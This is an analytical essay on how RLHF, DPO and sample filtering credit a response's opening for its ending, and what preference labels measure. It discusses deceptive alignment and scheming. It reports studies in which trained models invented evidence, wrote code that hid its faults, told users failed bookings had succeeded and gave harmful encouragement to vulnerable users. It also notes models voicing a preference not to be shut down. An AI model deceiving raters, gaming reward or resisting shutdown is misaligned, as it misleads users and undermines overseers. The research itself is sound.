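The expectation covers every way the starting model might complete the response, so each word's probability depends on what could come after it. In the example, $F$ is 0.80 before the first word, 1 after A and 0.48 after B. The formula gives A a probability of $0.5\times e^{(1-0.80)/0.5}$, or about 0.74, as before.

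B's value of 0.48 is higher than its original expected score of 0.25 because the optimal policy will choose the scoring word 71% of the time. It is lower than 0.71 because the KL penalty for choosing that word so often is 0.23. The penalty therefore affects earlier words too, by lowering the value of an opening that the policy will need to follow with unusual choices. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) makes this point about the training step as well as the optimum.

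Zhang measures the penalty relative to the model that generated the training data, but the algebra is the same for any fixed starting model. The formula assumes that the policy writes every later word. If a search tool or a user supplies some of them, the policy cannot reweight those words and has to average over them using the probabilities with which the tool or user produces them.

The size of the penalty determines how far the opening moves:

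| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Probability of A | Probability of the scoring word after B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

As $\beta$ falls towards zero, the probability of A approaches 0.8. With no penalty, any mixture of A and B is equally good once the policy can always finish B well, but even a tiny penalty favours the mixture closest to the starting model.

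Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference. The starting model is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and the trained policy is an updated prediction. They conclude that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for this kind of fine-tuning. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) builds on their result and discusses RLHF as a way to condition a pretrained predictor. This description might suggest that the trained model is still only predicting.

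The Bayesian description applies to the same probabilities, so calling the result a prediction doesn't remove the look-ahead. If a text turned out well, that is evidence that it began with A, so the update favours A because of what follows it. The Bayesian view makes the limits of the update clearer. With scores between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.5$, no text can become more than 7.4 times as probable as it was, and a text that the starting model could never write stays impossible.

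Real training only approximates this optimum, because the network may be unable to represent it and the run may stop early. *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that using an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training at a chosen distance from the starting model. According to Lambert, many developers who train reasoning models have dropped the penalty. The formula is a better guide to the direction of the incentive than to the probabilities in a finished model.

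### Direct preference optimisation

Many developers skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on a fixed collection of preferred and rejected responses with the loss

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

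DPO uses the loss for fitting a reward model, with $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of the score. As in maximum-likelihood training, the model generates no text during training and each word's context comes from the data, but this alone doesn't show that DPO is consequence-blind.

Its solution still takes later words into account. If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula and the data cover all possible responses, the loss is lowest at the same $\pi^*$ as before. In the example, A again ends up at 0.74.

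The look-ahead comes from the labels, because the labeller read each response to the end before judging it. In a pair sampled from the starting model, one response might begin with A and the other with B. A's response wins half the time if B's ending also scores and 73% of the time if it doesn't, or about 67% of the time overall. DPO pushes up the probability of every word in the preferred response, including the opening, and pushes down the words of the rejected one, so on average A becomes more likely relative to B. If both responses begin with A, the two pushes on the opening cancel out.

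Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, work out how the credit divides among the words at the optimum. For a word $a$ after the partial response $s$,

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=r(s,a)+V^*(sa)-V^*(s)$$

where $r(s,a)$ is any reward paid at that word and $V^*$ is the value that Zhang calls $F$, except that it is zero once the response is complete. For the opening A the right-hand side is $0+1-0.80=0.20$, and for the word after it $1+0-1=0$. All the credit goes to the opening, although the score was for the second word. The model had no choice about that word, and it did have a choice about the opening.

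Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on summaries of Reddit posts. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary and the job level. The trained model's log-ratios picked out the altered words and stayed about the same elsewhere. This shows that DPO can locate errors from labels on whole responses, but the evidence comes from a few examples and doesn't measure whether openings gain credit for what follows them.

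*Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) adds the caution that the equation holds at the optimum, and an arbitrary model's log-ratios need not satisfy it. Judging a whole response also doesn't by itself determine how to divide the credit among its words, so a trained model has to infer that from other examples or from what it had already learned. A given DPO model may therefore look ahead less than the formula suggests, although its training rewards looking ahead.

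### Maximum likelihood on selected samples

Ordinary maximum-likelihood training can have the same effect if someone selected the training texts by how they turned out. Suppose the starting model writes many texts, and the developer keeps only those that score 1 and then trains the model to predict them. Of all the samples, the developer keeps half that begin with A and one in eight that begin with B, where both fractions are shares of the total. A therefore begins $0.5/0.625=80\%$ of the kept texts, so the best predictor gives A a probability of 0.8.

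The loss is the same as in pretraining. The selection step gave each opening credit for the word that followed, because it kept or discarded the opening according to that word.

Developers call this rejection-sampling fine-tuning or reinforced fine-tuning. According to *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025), one version, STaR, starts each round from the original pretrained model, while another, RAFT, continues from the current one. *Agent Q* (2024) points out that such methods have no explicit KL penalty, so only the number of training rounds limits how far the model moves.

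Filtering is mathematically close to reinforcement learning as well. As *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains, filtering gives each kept sample a weight of one, whereas REINFORCE weights every sample by its score. When the scores are all 0 or 1, these weights are the same, so the first training step on the kept samples points in the same direction as the policy gradient. The two methods diverge later because the filtered samples stay fixed, while reinforcement learning draws new ones from the updated policy. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) proves that, for tasks with a single correct answer, maximum likelihood training on the successful samples maximises a lower bound on the expected reward.

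A developer can also keep all the samples and weight them unequally. Advantage-weighted regression (one of the methods compared in Zhu, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*) multiplies each word's log-likelihood by $e^{\text{Adv}/\lambda}$, where Adv is the critic's credit for the word and $\lambda$ is a temperature, unrelated to the PPO setting with the same symbol. In the example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of A to 0.82. This is higher than the KL-penalised optimum of 0.74 because the weights for B depend on how the old policy would have finished it.

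Selection can happen without any training. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a system generates $n$ responses and delivers the one with the highest score. With four samples and ties broken at random, 78% of the delivered texts in the example would begin with A. The model's probabilities stay at 0.5, so it has gained no incentive, but users see the same shift towards openings that lead to high-scoring responses. If the developer then fine-tunes it on the delivered texts, the model's probabilities shift in the same direction.

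Best-of-$n$ outputs can come close to the KL-penalised optimum. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves this in the limit for a simplified kind of language model. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example in which the gap closes only at around 50 samples. Researchers often use the formula $\log n-(n-1)/n$ to estimate how far selection has moved the outputs, but *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that it can be badly wrong. For four samples, the formula gives a divergence of 0.64, but the true figure in the two-word example is 0.38.

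Reward-conditioned training keeps every sample. The developer puts each sample's score in front of it as a label, trains the model to predict the labelled samples, and asks for a high score when using the model. In the example, a model that has learned the data perfectly would open with A 80% of the time after the label "1" and never after the label "0". The label comes before the text, but the developer computes it from the ending, so the model has information about how the text will end even when it predicts the first word. Korbak and colleagues derive the KL-penalised optimum in much the same way, by conditioning the starting model on a variable that marks a text as good.

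The same shift would appear if people had written the texts and an editor had kept only those with good endings, but the model would then be imitating a selected collection rather than being rewarded for its own outputs. When the model generates the samples itself, its earlier choices of opening are rewarded, so repeated filtering is in practice a form of reinforcement learning.

Judging a training stage therefore requires checking both the loss and the data. The questions about the loss are whether the model's own words enter the contexts, and whether anything computed from a whole response multiplies the terms for its early words or sets their sign. The questions about the data are who wrote the texts and what determined which ones were kept, how they were weighted and what labels they received. A filter applied to finished responses can favor an opening because of its ending, which a filter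 based only on the prompt cannot do.

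## Decide whether credit within a response is a concern

When training credits early words for the later words of the same response, the model has an incentive to arrange its text so that the whole response scores well. How much this matters depends on what earns a high score and on what the response can do before it is scored. The model learns to build up to clear explanations if those score well, or to misleading ones if those do. In either case, the credit doesn't cover anything that happens after the response is scored.

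### A dispute about myopia

A 2023 forum post, *Review of AI Alignment Progress*, described language models as fairly myopic and suggested that AI could become as general-purpose as people while remaining less inclined to pursue goals. One commenter objected that RLHF "breaks myopia" and makes models more agentic, or goal-seeking. Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, replied that RLHF doesn't do this in any interesting sense.

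Another commenter then defended the objection. In pretraining, a model has to predict one token from a dataset, while in RLHF it has to produce tokens that together make a response people will rate highly. A capable enough model will therefore do better in RLHF if it considers which words now will make a good response easier to reach. The commenter added that a perfect pretrained model needs little more skill at pursuing goals than the people who wrote its training text, whereas the best possible RLHF score would go to a superintelligence that chose each word to manipulate the human judge, or a model of that judge.

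Christiano answered that RLHF basically teaches a model to predict the next token of a high-reward text. Ordinary training text also often comes from authors pursuing goals, or was selected for its effects. Both kinds of training therefore produce goal-directed behaviour, and it is unclear in both cases how the objective shapes the model's thinking.

As a test case, the commenter imagined a game whose human players always make the same weak move without noticing. A model that imitates them will make it too, but reinforcement learning should eventually find a better move. Christiano agreed, and added that a pretrained model might also play better than people if its prompt said that the player had won.

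This example shows how far these two descriptions agree. Suppose the starting model plays the better move once in 1,000 games, and this move wins 90% of the time while the usual one wins 50%. Predicting the moves of winners multiplies the odds of the better move by $0.9/0.5=1.8$. A pretrained model given the text "the player won" can make this adjustment once, but reinforcement learning can repeat it because each round draws new games from the improved model.

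| Rounds of selecting winners | Probability of the better move |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.18% |
| 5 | 1.9% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 15 | 87% |
| 20 | 99% |

"Predicting the next move of a winning game" describes each round accurately but gives little idea of the result of many rounds. With a KL penalty, the probability of the better move would stop rising early. If a win earned a reward of 1, the penalty weight were 0.1 and there were no other choices to make, the best policy would play the better move only about 5% of the time.

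The commenter granted that people select training text for its effects, so pretraining data reflect goals too. Christiano accepted that RLHF introduces a new kind of failure, in which an output harms the people evaluating it or changes the world during the evaluation. He also expected RLHF to eventually lead to systems that try to fool and manipulate human raters.

They still disagreed about the link to the most serious risk. Arguments about a "treacherous turn" concern a model that has a goal extending far beyond the current response and behaves well in training only so that it can pursue that goal later. Christiano said he would be "totally fine" with an RLHF model that optimised over a single episode. He asked for someone to write out the steps from RLHF to a treacherous turn so that others could criticise them. Both said they did not know why they disagreed.

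The commenter is right that the opening of a response gains credit from what follows it, but Christiano is right that this incentive ends with the score and so is not the long-term aim in the risk arguments. Christiano's concession about fooling raters is the most useful part of the exchange for judging a training set-up, because a model needs no aim beyond the response to fool them. If a fixed reward model gives the score, the equivalent failure is poor text that the reward model scores as good work.

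### What models say about themselves

Both sides cited *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), an Anthropic paper by Ethan Perez and colleagues. The researchers had language models write evaluation questions, then compared the answers of models that differed in size and amount of RLHF.

The commenter who opened the dispute quoted a summary by Evan Hubinger, who collaborated on the paper. Some models expressed a preference not to be shut down, a willingness to give up short-term gain for long-term gain, and a willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. Most of these measures generally rose with model size and the number of RLHF steps. Hubinger considered these results some of the most concrete evidence that models were becoming more agentic in potentially concerning ways. The preference model, which supplies the reward, often favored the agentic answers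 even more strongly than the trained models did, and Hubinger expected later models to match it.

Christiano read the results differently. The RLHF models showed the same level of "myopia" as ordinary language models. They expressed a stronger desire to survive but were less willing to accept that the end justifies the means. The largest changes were towards liberalism and agreeableness, followed by Confucianism. Christiano pointed out that reinforcement learning doesn't in itself make models Confucian, so the change must reflect what the raters liked. Supervised training on similar answers would probably have much the same effect.

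Christiano has the stronger argument. If raters like a sentence in which the model asks to stay switched on, training rewards the sentence, whether or not the model would do anything to avoid a shutdown. A short answer to a questionnaire also leaves almost no later text to influence, so it can hardly test whether a model chooses words for their effect on what follows. The result about the preference model does indicate which statements the training was rewarding.

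### Stories that ended in weddings

An early anecdote shows steering within a response more clearly. According to Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), Christiano's team at OpenAI accidentally trained a GPT model too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment. Whatever the prompt, the model's text ended up describing a wedding party. It usually reached the wedding by reasonable steps, though at least once it inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about one.

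Credit for later words would produce such steps. A sentence in which two characters meet can earn credit without being especially cheerful if it brings the wedding closer. One commenter on the post suggested that the sentiment predictor was weak and probably more confident about weddings than about other happy events, which made a wedding the best ending for any story. This explanation does not require the model to have goals for anything after the end of the text. The account is informal and gives no measurements. The reward also came from a sentiment score, which is much cruder than a judgement of overall quality.

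The same kind of credit has an ordinary use in teaching people to avoid lines of thought that lead them astray, because they experience the results many steps later. In dxu and habryka's dialogue *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, one speaker points out that a model imitating human text gets no such correction. If something leads it into a mistake, it can make the same mistake every time.

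Even rare mistakes add up over a long text. If each token has a 0.1% chance of derailing a response, a 500-token response has about a 39% chance of going wrong. A model trained on the final score can learn to avoid openings that it tends to finish badly. Removing all credit between words would prevent the unwanted steering, but it would also remove this benefit.

### Shared passages in RLHF responses

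In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) measured how RLHF changes what models write. They compared base models from two families, Llama 2 and OLMo, with RLHF versions (Llama 2 Chat, Tulu 2 and a tuned OLMo). The RLHF models were worse at predicting existing text from nine collections, even when the text resembled the chat data used to tune them. Further training on each collection did not close the gap.

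The researchers then sampled 100 responses to each of 80 short prompts. They used nucleus sampling, which draws each token from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen level. They set that level at 0.9 for the RLHF models and 0.7 for the base models, which made the overall variety of phrases similar.

The RLHF responses still had far more passages in common. For an average prompt, the most common run of about ten words appeared in 60% of the responses, and about a quarter shared a run of 25 words, roughly a sentence.

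To find where these passages fell, the researchers aligned the responses with a bioinformatics program that matches similar sequences. They looked for "anchor spans", passages of at least 30 characters that appeared at the same point in at least 20% of the responses. When they asked an RLHF model about the differences between Python and JavaScript, nearly all 100 answers shared a series of these spans in the same order. The base model's answers had no comparable structure. RLHF responses overlapped most near the beginning and the end, so those that had diverged in the middle tended to become similar again.

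Li and colleagues also found that RLHF models continuing their own text gave the most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for base models. On text written by people, the RLHF models were slightly less certain than the base models. Low variety alone did not explain the RLHF models' confidence on their own text. When the researchers adjusted the largest Llama 2 RLHF model to be about as varied as its base model, the base model was still less confident, even on text it had written by always picking the most likely token.

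Finally, they tested for information about later words with linear probes, simple predictors that read a model's activations. The probes used activations from layer 28 of the 32 layers in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to predict tokens one to three places beyond the next one. They were more accurate for the RLHF model on its own text than for the base model on its own text.

Li and colleagues interpret the anchor spans as an implicit blueprint. They argue that a system working towards a distant goal must be able to predict roughly what it will do later, and that a base model's wide range of possible continuations makes this hard. Settling on familiar passages would keep the response at points from which the model can reliably finish it well. If so, each anchor would receive credit because of the text it makes possible, and the blueprint would be a future-directed effect within the response.

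### Planning or concentrated probability

The probe results do not establish that RLHF models plan further ahead. Li and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to the more predictable text that these models write. The base model also predicted the RLHF model's future tokens better than the RLHF model predicted the base model's, as we would expect if RLHF mainly changed the text rather than the model's ability to look ahead.

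Training on reward can make a model strongly favor one response without any planning. Suppose two versions of a response are equally common in the starting model and one scores 0.1 higher. With a KL penalty of weight 0.02, the best policy multiplies the odds of the better version by $e^{0.1/0.02}=e^5$, or about 148, and so produces it 99.3% of the time. The usual reward model scores each response separately, so it doesn't reward variety across responses. Even a small, consistent preference for one phrase can make that phrase appear almost everywhere.

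Asking a model for a random number is a useful check, because naming one number leaves little to plan. *Mysteries of mode collapse* describes such a test on text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model tuned to follow instructions. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the model usually favoured 97, 33 or 42 and gave its top choice a probability of roughly 10% to 70%. The original GPT-3 spread its choices much more evenly, with a slight preference for 42.

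The post's original title blamed RLHF for this behaviour. Its author later added a correction after learning from several credible sources that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. OpenAI had said only that its method was similar but slightly different and used the same human feedback data. Strong concentration therefore can't by itself show that a model was trained with reinforcement learning, let alone that it plans. Supervised training can have a similar effect, particularly when the training texts were selected by score.

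Some of the post's other observations look more like steering. When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 said there was no single answer and ended by leaving the matter to the individual. When the author changed words partway through and let the model continue, it fitted the new words in, then in several cases returned to almost the same ending. Making the model's choices moderately more random hardly changed the responses, and making them much more random produced nonsense.

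A model could end a response in a familiar way because it planned that ending from the start, or because it learned that answers to such questions end that way and produces the stock sentence only when it gets to the conclusion. The text would be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers need to find a representation of the ending early in the response and show that changing it alters the words leading up to the ending.

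Hanna and Ameisen's experiments used this kind of intervention. They give little reason to think that preference training creates planning, though they do not rule out longer plans in other models.

One commenter on *Mysteries of mode collapse* proposed an explanation between the two. A pretrained model may already identify several promising ways for a text to continue, but raise the probability of each one's first word only slightly, since most texts continue differently. Fine-tuning could then teach it to follow those continuations much more consistently, because they tend to score well. The model would look ahead about as much as before, but its look-ahead would influence the text more. This fits both the shared passages and the planning found in pretrained models, though it remains a guess. Such a change matters to someone assessing a training set-up even if the model gains no new ability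 to plan, because the planning it already does would steer the text more strongly.

### Aims beyond the episode

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines an episode as the period over which training pressures a model to optimise. This period can differ from a natural-looking unit such as a conversation. An aim beyond the episode concerns results that come too late to affect the reward, so it has to arise without direct reward for those results.

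An open-ended aim such as "be helpful" might arise because it is simpler than "be helpful until this response is over", which needs an end date. During training, the model would often write the same words under either aim, and the reward could not then distinguish them. Training would push against the open-ended aim if it led the model to give up some of its present score for a later benefit, so the aim could survive most easily where it didn't affect the score.

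A judge's forecasts could also teach a model to choose actions for their long-term results. Suppose a programmer rates each code change by how many users it is likely to attract over the next year. The model may learn to make the same forecast and pick changes that do well on it. Real users don't affect the reward, because the programmer gives the rating before any of them arrive. But the model would still have learned to choose actions by their expected results long after the episode, and it might keep doing so when the programmer is no longer there to check the forecast.

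The route that most worries safety researchers is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training to protect an aim its developers did not intend. A model that cares about something slightly different from the reward, and only within the current episode, will sometimes pursue that aim even when doing so lowers its score. If it came to care about the longer term, and understood that training could change it, it would have a reason to score well now and pursue its own aim later. Its score would rise, so training could favour longer-term aims without ever rewarding the later outcome.

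Training could also solve the problem by correcting the aim. The deceptive route is more likely only if gradient descent can extend the model's time horizon more easily than it can give the model the right aim. An aim such as "do whatever the developers want" may be fairly short to specify, but it has to connect to the model's own understanding of what the developers want. Nobody knows which change is easier in a large language model. Christiano has called the chance of deceptive alignment emerging despite simple countermeasures an open empirical question, and thinks the existing arguments make it plausible but cannot justify a probability of 90% over one of 50%.

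None of these routes clearly depends on credit passing between words. A pretrained model, the comparison Christiano asked for, could also have a long-term aim and predict text well to protect it. It could pick up such an aim by imitating people who have one. Removing credit within responses would therefore not guarantee that a model lacked long-term aims.

Credit within a response may still make such aims more likely, because a model that has learned to choose words by their results already has some of what it would need to pursue a longer-term goal. One participant in the forum discussions expected training that isn't myopic to find deceptive systems unless something specific prevented it. That argument is a reason to study the connection, but it doesn't establish how strong the effect is or at what level of ability it would appear.

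If a fixed reward model scores single responses and the language model cannot act outside its text, the immediate concern is which responses the reward model wrongly scores highly. Whether the language model has aims beyond the current response is a separate hypothesis that needs evidence from tests of the trained model. If the language model can run code or send messages before the score arrives, credit within the response also covers the effects of those actions, so harmful effects outside the text can earn reward even though the episode is still one response long.

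## Ask what the preference labels measure

A reward model learns to predict the labels in its training data, so the effects that training can reward depend on what those labels recorded and when. If people judged each response right after reading it, training rewards text that looks likely to turn out well. If the labels recorded what users did a day or a month later, training rewards text that seems likely to lead to that behaviour, even though each episode is only one response long.

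### What a frozen reward model can credit

A frozen reward model doesn't change while the policy trains. If it scores single responses, as in the InstructGPT recipe, it scores each response before any real person acts on it, so the response's real consequences don't affect its score.

The score still contains information about consequences, because the labellers cared about them. Someone comparing two replies about a leaking pipe will prefer the one that seems more likely to stop the leak. This is a guess, because neither reply has been tried. The reward model learns to predict that guess from the text, and the policy learns to write text that the reward model scores highly.

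Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that human feedback generally works this way. In their example, a rater compares two pieces of reasoning that haven't yet reached an answer. The rater prefers the one that seems to be heading toward a good answer, but the preference can reverse if the rater imagines a worse continuation. The paper cites psychological research on how people simulate future outcomes, and its training method, based on this idea, improved results on mathematical reasoning and preference datasets. These improvements are only indirect evidence about what raters think, but judging advice seems to require some forecast of its results.

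These forecasts cause trouble when the text itself can make them wrong. Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. Give a purchase that meets the customer's need a value of 1, a purchase that doesn't a value of −1, and no purchase a value of 0. An honest reply leads to no purchase, so it is worth 0. A false reply claims that one of the sets has 8K. If a rater believes the claim with probability $q$, the purchase appears to be worth

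$$q\cdot 1+(1-q)\cdot(-1)=2q-1$$

The false reply looks better than the honest one whenever $q$ is above 0.5. At $q=0.9$ the difference is 0.8, and a rater who follows the Bradley–Terry formula prefers the false reply 69% of the time. A rater who already knows that the set lacks 8K values the false reply at −1 and prefers it only 27% of the time. Labels based on forecasts can therefore reward a false claim when raters are easy to convince, and honesty when they are suspicious or well informed.

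Three kinds of label would treat this conversation differently:

| Label | Question about the advice | What training favours |
|---|---|---|
| A judgement on reading | Does it look like good advice? | Text that makes a rater expect a good purchase |
| A judgement after the outcome | Was it good advice, now that you know what the set can do? | Text that leads to purchases that turn out well, as far as the rater can see |
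| A later behaviour | Did the customer come back within a month? | Text that customers tend to come back after, whatever the reason |

### Judgements made on reading

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on such judgements makes a model more convincing without making it more accurate. The study used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks. In one, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a coding problem.

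The researchers used two reward models for the question-answering task, in separate runs. One was trained on the judgements of people who had evaluated answers and arguments without a time limit. The other was trained on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies to their own prompts. For the coding task, the researchers had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model. They had noticed that people check programs mainly by writing a few simple tests, so they gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset.

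Thirty-five experienced readers and ten students with programming experience then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each answer or ten minutes for each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

| Reward used in training | Share of judgements that were wrong | Share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|
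| Untimed judgements of answers and arguments | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Chatbot Arena preferences | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Two simple program tests | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

After the model was trained, the share of outputs that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. In the first row, evaluators did worse than if they had guessed between the two answers. They tried at least as hard as before, since they still used the full three minutes on answers and spent slightly longer on programs.

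The trained models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that people look for first. In one example, a trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in the dataset. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

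These evaluators' verdicts were never used in the reward, so the models had no incentive to mislead them in particular. The models learned to write text that scored well against a fixed standard, and that text also misled people. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the outputs became more accurate, and the wrong ones misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from what the reward measured rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The short time limits probably made the evaluators easier to fool, though one of the reward models was trained on judgments from people with no time limit.

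Ratings from users have the same weakness if they come before the user finds out what happened. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained a model on feedback from simulated users. In one test, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed with an error they couldn't see. They tended to give poor feedback when the model admitted the failure, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. A real customer would discover the lie when they tried to use the booking, long after giving the rating.

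In another test, which simulated therapy conversations, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users and give them harmful encouragement, while behaving normally with the others. An average rating across all users could easily hide this pattern. Language models simulated the users, so the experiment shows what such labels can reward but not how often real people give this feedback.

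### Judgements made after the outcome

One response to these failures is to delay the label until the rater knows how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compare the two approaches formally. Write $z$ for the person's state of mind after a conversation, $w$ for the true state of the world, and $U(w,z)$ for how well things can be expected to go once the person acts. The two values are

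$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[U(w,z)\big],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P}\big[U(w,z)\big]$$

Foresight averages over the person's beliefs $b$, which the model's reply can change. Hindsight averages over the predictions $P$ of a separate simulator that doesn't read the conversation. A false claim about a television can change $b$ but not $P$, so under hindsight it doesn't make the purchase look better than it is.

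The state of mind $z$ appears in both formulas because it affects what the person does. The model can therefore still gain reward by influencing the person's decision, and under hindsight labels that reward depends on how the decision turns out. Hindsight labels remove the reward for raising false hopes but add one for later results, within the period the labels cover.

Liang and colleagues also work out how much a label can miss by coming too early. Suppose each step after the conversation brings a benefit between 0 and 1, and each step counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. If the rater sees the first $N$ steps, the rest can change the comparison between two responses by at most

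$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, this limit is 9 if the rater sees no later steps, about 1.1 if they see 20 and about 0.05 if they see 50. The rater's hindsight can still be far from complete if the important consequences come late.

Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and exposing people to bad ones may be unethical, so the researchers simulated the outcomes, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In their main test, an assistant advised a customer choosing among three products. The assistant could see every product feature, but the customer had to ask about them. Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, simulated the outcome and compared pairs of conversations, either right after the customer's decision or after learning whether the product met the customer's needs. The researchers trained two smaller Llama models on 10,000 of these comparisons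 for each task.

The researchers measured the customer's true utility on a scale like the one in the television example, except that a suitable purchase lost value if the customer overpaid. The simulated customer also rated the service, and the researchers converted these ratings to a scale from −1 to 1. After PPO training on immediate judgements, Llama-2-7B had an average rating of 0.97 but an average utility of −0.71, because the purchases were usually unsuitable. With hindsight labels, its average rating fell to 0.41, but its average utility rose to 0.18.

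The researchers then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B, trained with DPO, on 200 people. Participants chatted with an assistant, decided whether to buy a product, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, gave a second rating, and chose whether to keep it.

| Labels used in training | First rating (out of 5) | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
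|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements made straight away | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Judgements made after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who surveyed customers at the end of the chat would have had no reason to prefer the honest assistant. The training also affected performance outside shopping. Accuracy on HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise made-up information, fell from 57% to 50% after training on immediate judgements and was 58% after training on hindsight judgements.

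This is good evidence that the timing of a label matters, although the test was well suited to labels given in hindsight. The assistant knew facts that the customer didn't, and the customer could learn from a single check whether the advice had been sound. Advice about a career or a relationship can't be checked so easily, and the researchers accept that longer chains of consequences need more elaborate simulation. The human study also gave non-buyers no new information, so an assistant that talked someone out of a good purchase would not have been rated lower the second time.

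Simulated outcomes can be wrong as well. Liang and colleagues found that a weaker simulator, the assistant's own original model, still gave a positive utility of 0.12 with PPO. The assistant could not influence the simulator's mistakes, so it gained nothing by trying to create them, but it would still learn from them. These mistakes can be large. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) studied a language model that predicted the results of actions. A truthful judge compared possible outcomes, and training on those comparisons moved 33 to 43 percentage points of the model's probability onto outcomes that never occurred in the situation described. Training on actual outcomes kept the error to at most 1.4 points. Anyone relying on simulated hindsight therefore needs to know how the developers trained the simulator.

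### Later behaviour as the label

Developers can also skip the judgement and record what the user does next. Let $L=1$ if the user does a certain thing within a certain time after a response, such as sending another message within ten minutes or opening the app within a month. A reward model trained on these records learns

$$r(x,y)\approx P(L=1\mid x,y)$$

Reinforcement learning on single responses then raises the average of this predicted probability. Each episode ends with the response, but the label may cover the next month, so the policy can be rewarded for effects expected days later. The reward model bases its scores on what followed similar responses in the past, so training does not need to observe new users. If it predicts the effects of responses accurately, training on its scores favours the same text as waiting to see what each new user does.

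Recommender systems already use labels like this. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a service that recommends images called Pins. Ideally, the reward for a recommendation would be 1 if the user returns or remains active within a set window, and 0 otherwise. The paper approximates this reward by predicting whether the user will open the Pin and what they will do afterwards.

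Whether a user returns to an app is a very noisy label for a single chatbot reply, because people come back or stay away for many reasons. If half of all users return anyway and one style of reply raises this by one percentage point, developers need roughly 20,000 users per style to distinguish the effect from chance. They can instead use quicker signals and hope these also predict long-term use.

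*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes reward models trained on user behavior at Chai, an app where people talk to AI characters. One label marked a response as a success if the user sent at least a set number of messages after it. Another marked it as a success if the user didn't ask for a replacement. For each reply, the chatbot wrote four candidates and the app delivered the one the reward model scored highest. Using new users over 30 days, the researchers compared chatbots with three versions of the reward model to the same chatbot without one.

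| What the reward model predicted | Increase in average conversation length | Increase in users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | 23.6% | 12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a replacement | 3.6% | 24.7% |
| Both | 16.8% | 30.3% |

The retention figures have margins of about 4.5 percentage points, so the order of the last two rows is uncertain. Still, the label that lengthened conversations most seems to have improved retention least. The labels recorded what users did during the conversation, and day-30 retention only measured the result. The experiment therefore shows that choosing replies by a short-term reaction can change what people do a month later, but nobody rewarded the chatbot for that change. As with any best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy itself gained no incentive, though the researchers hoped to fine-tune the chatbot on later conversations.

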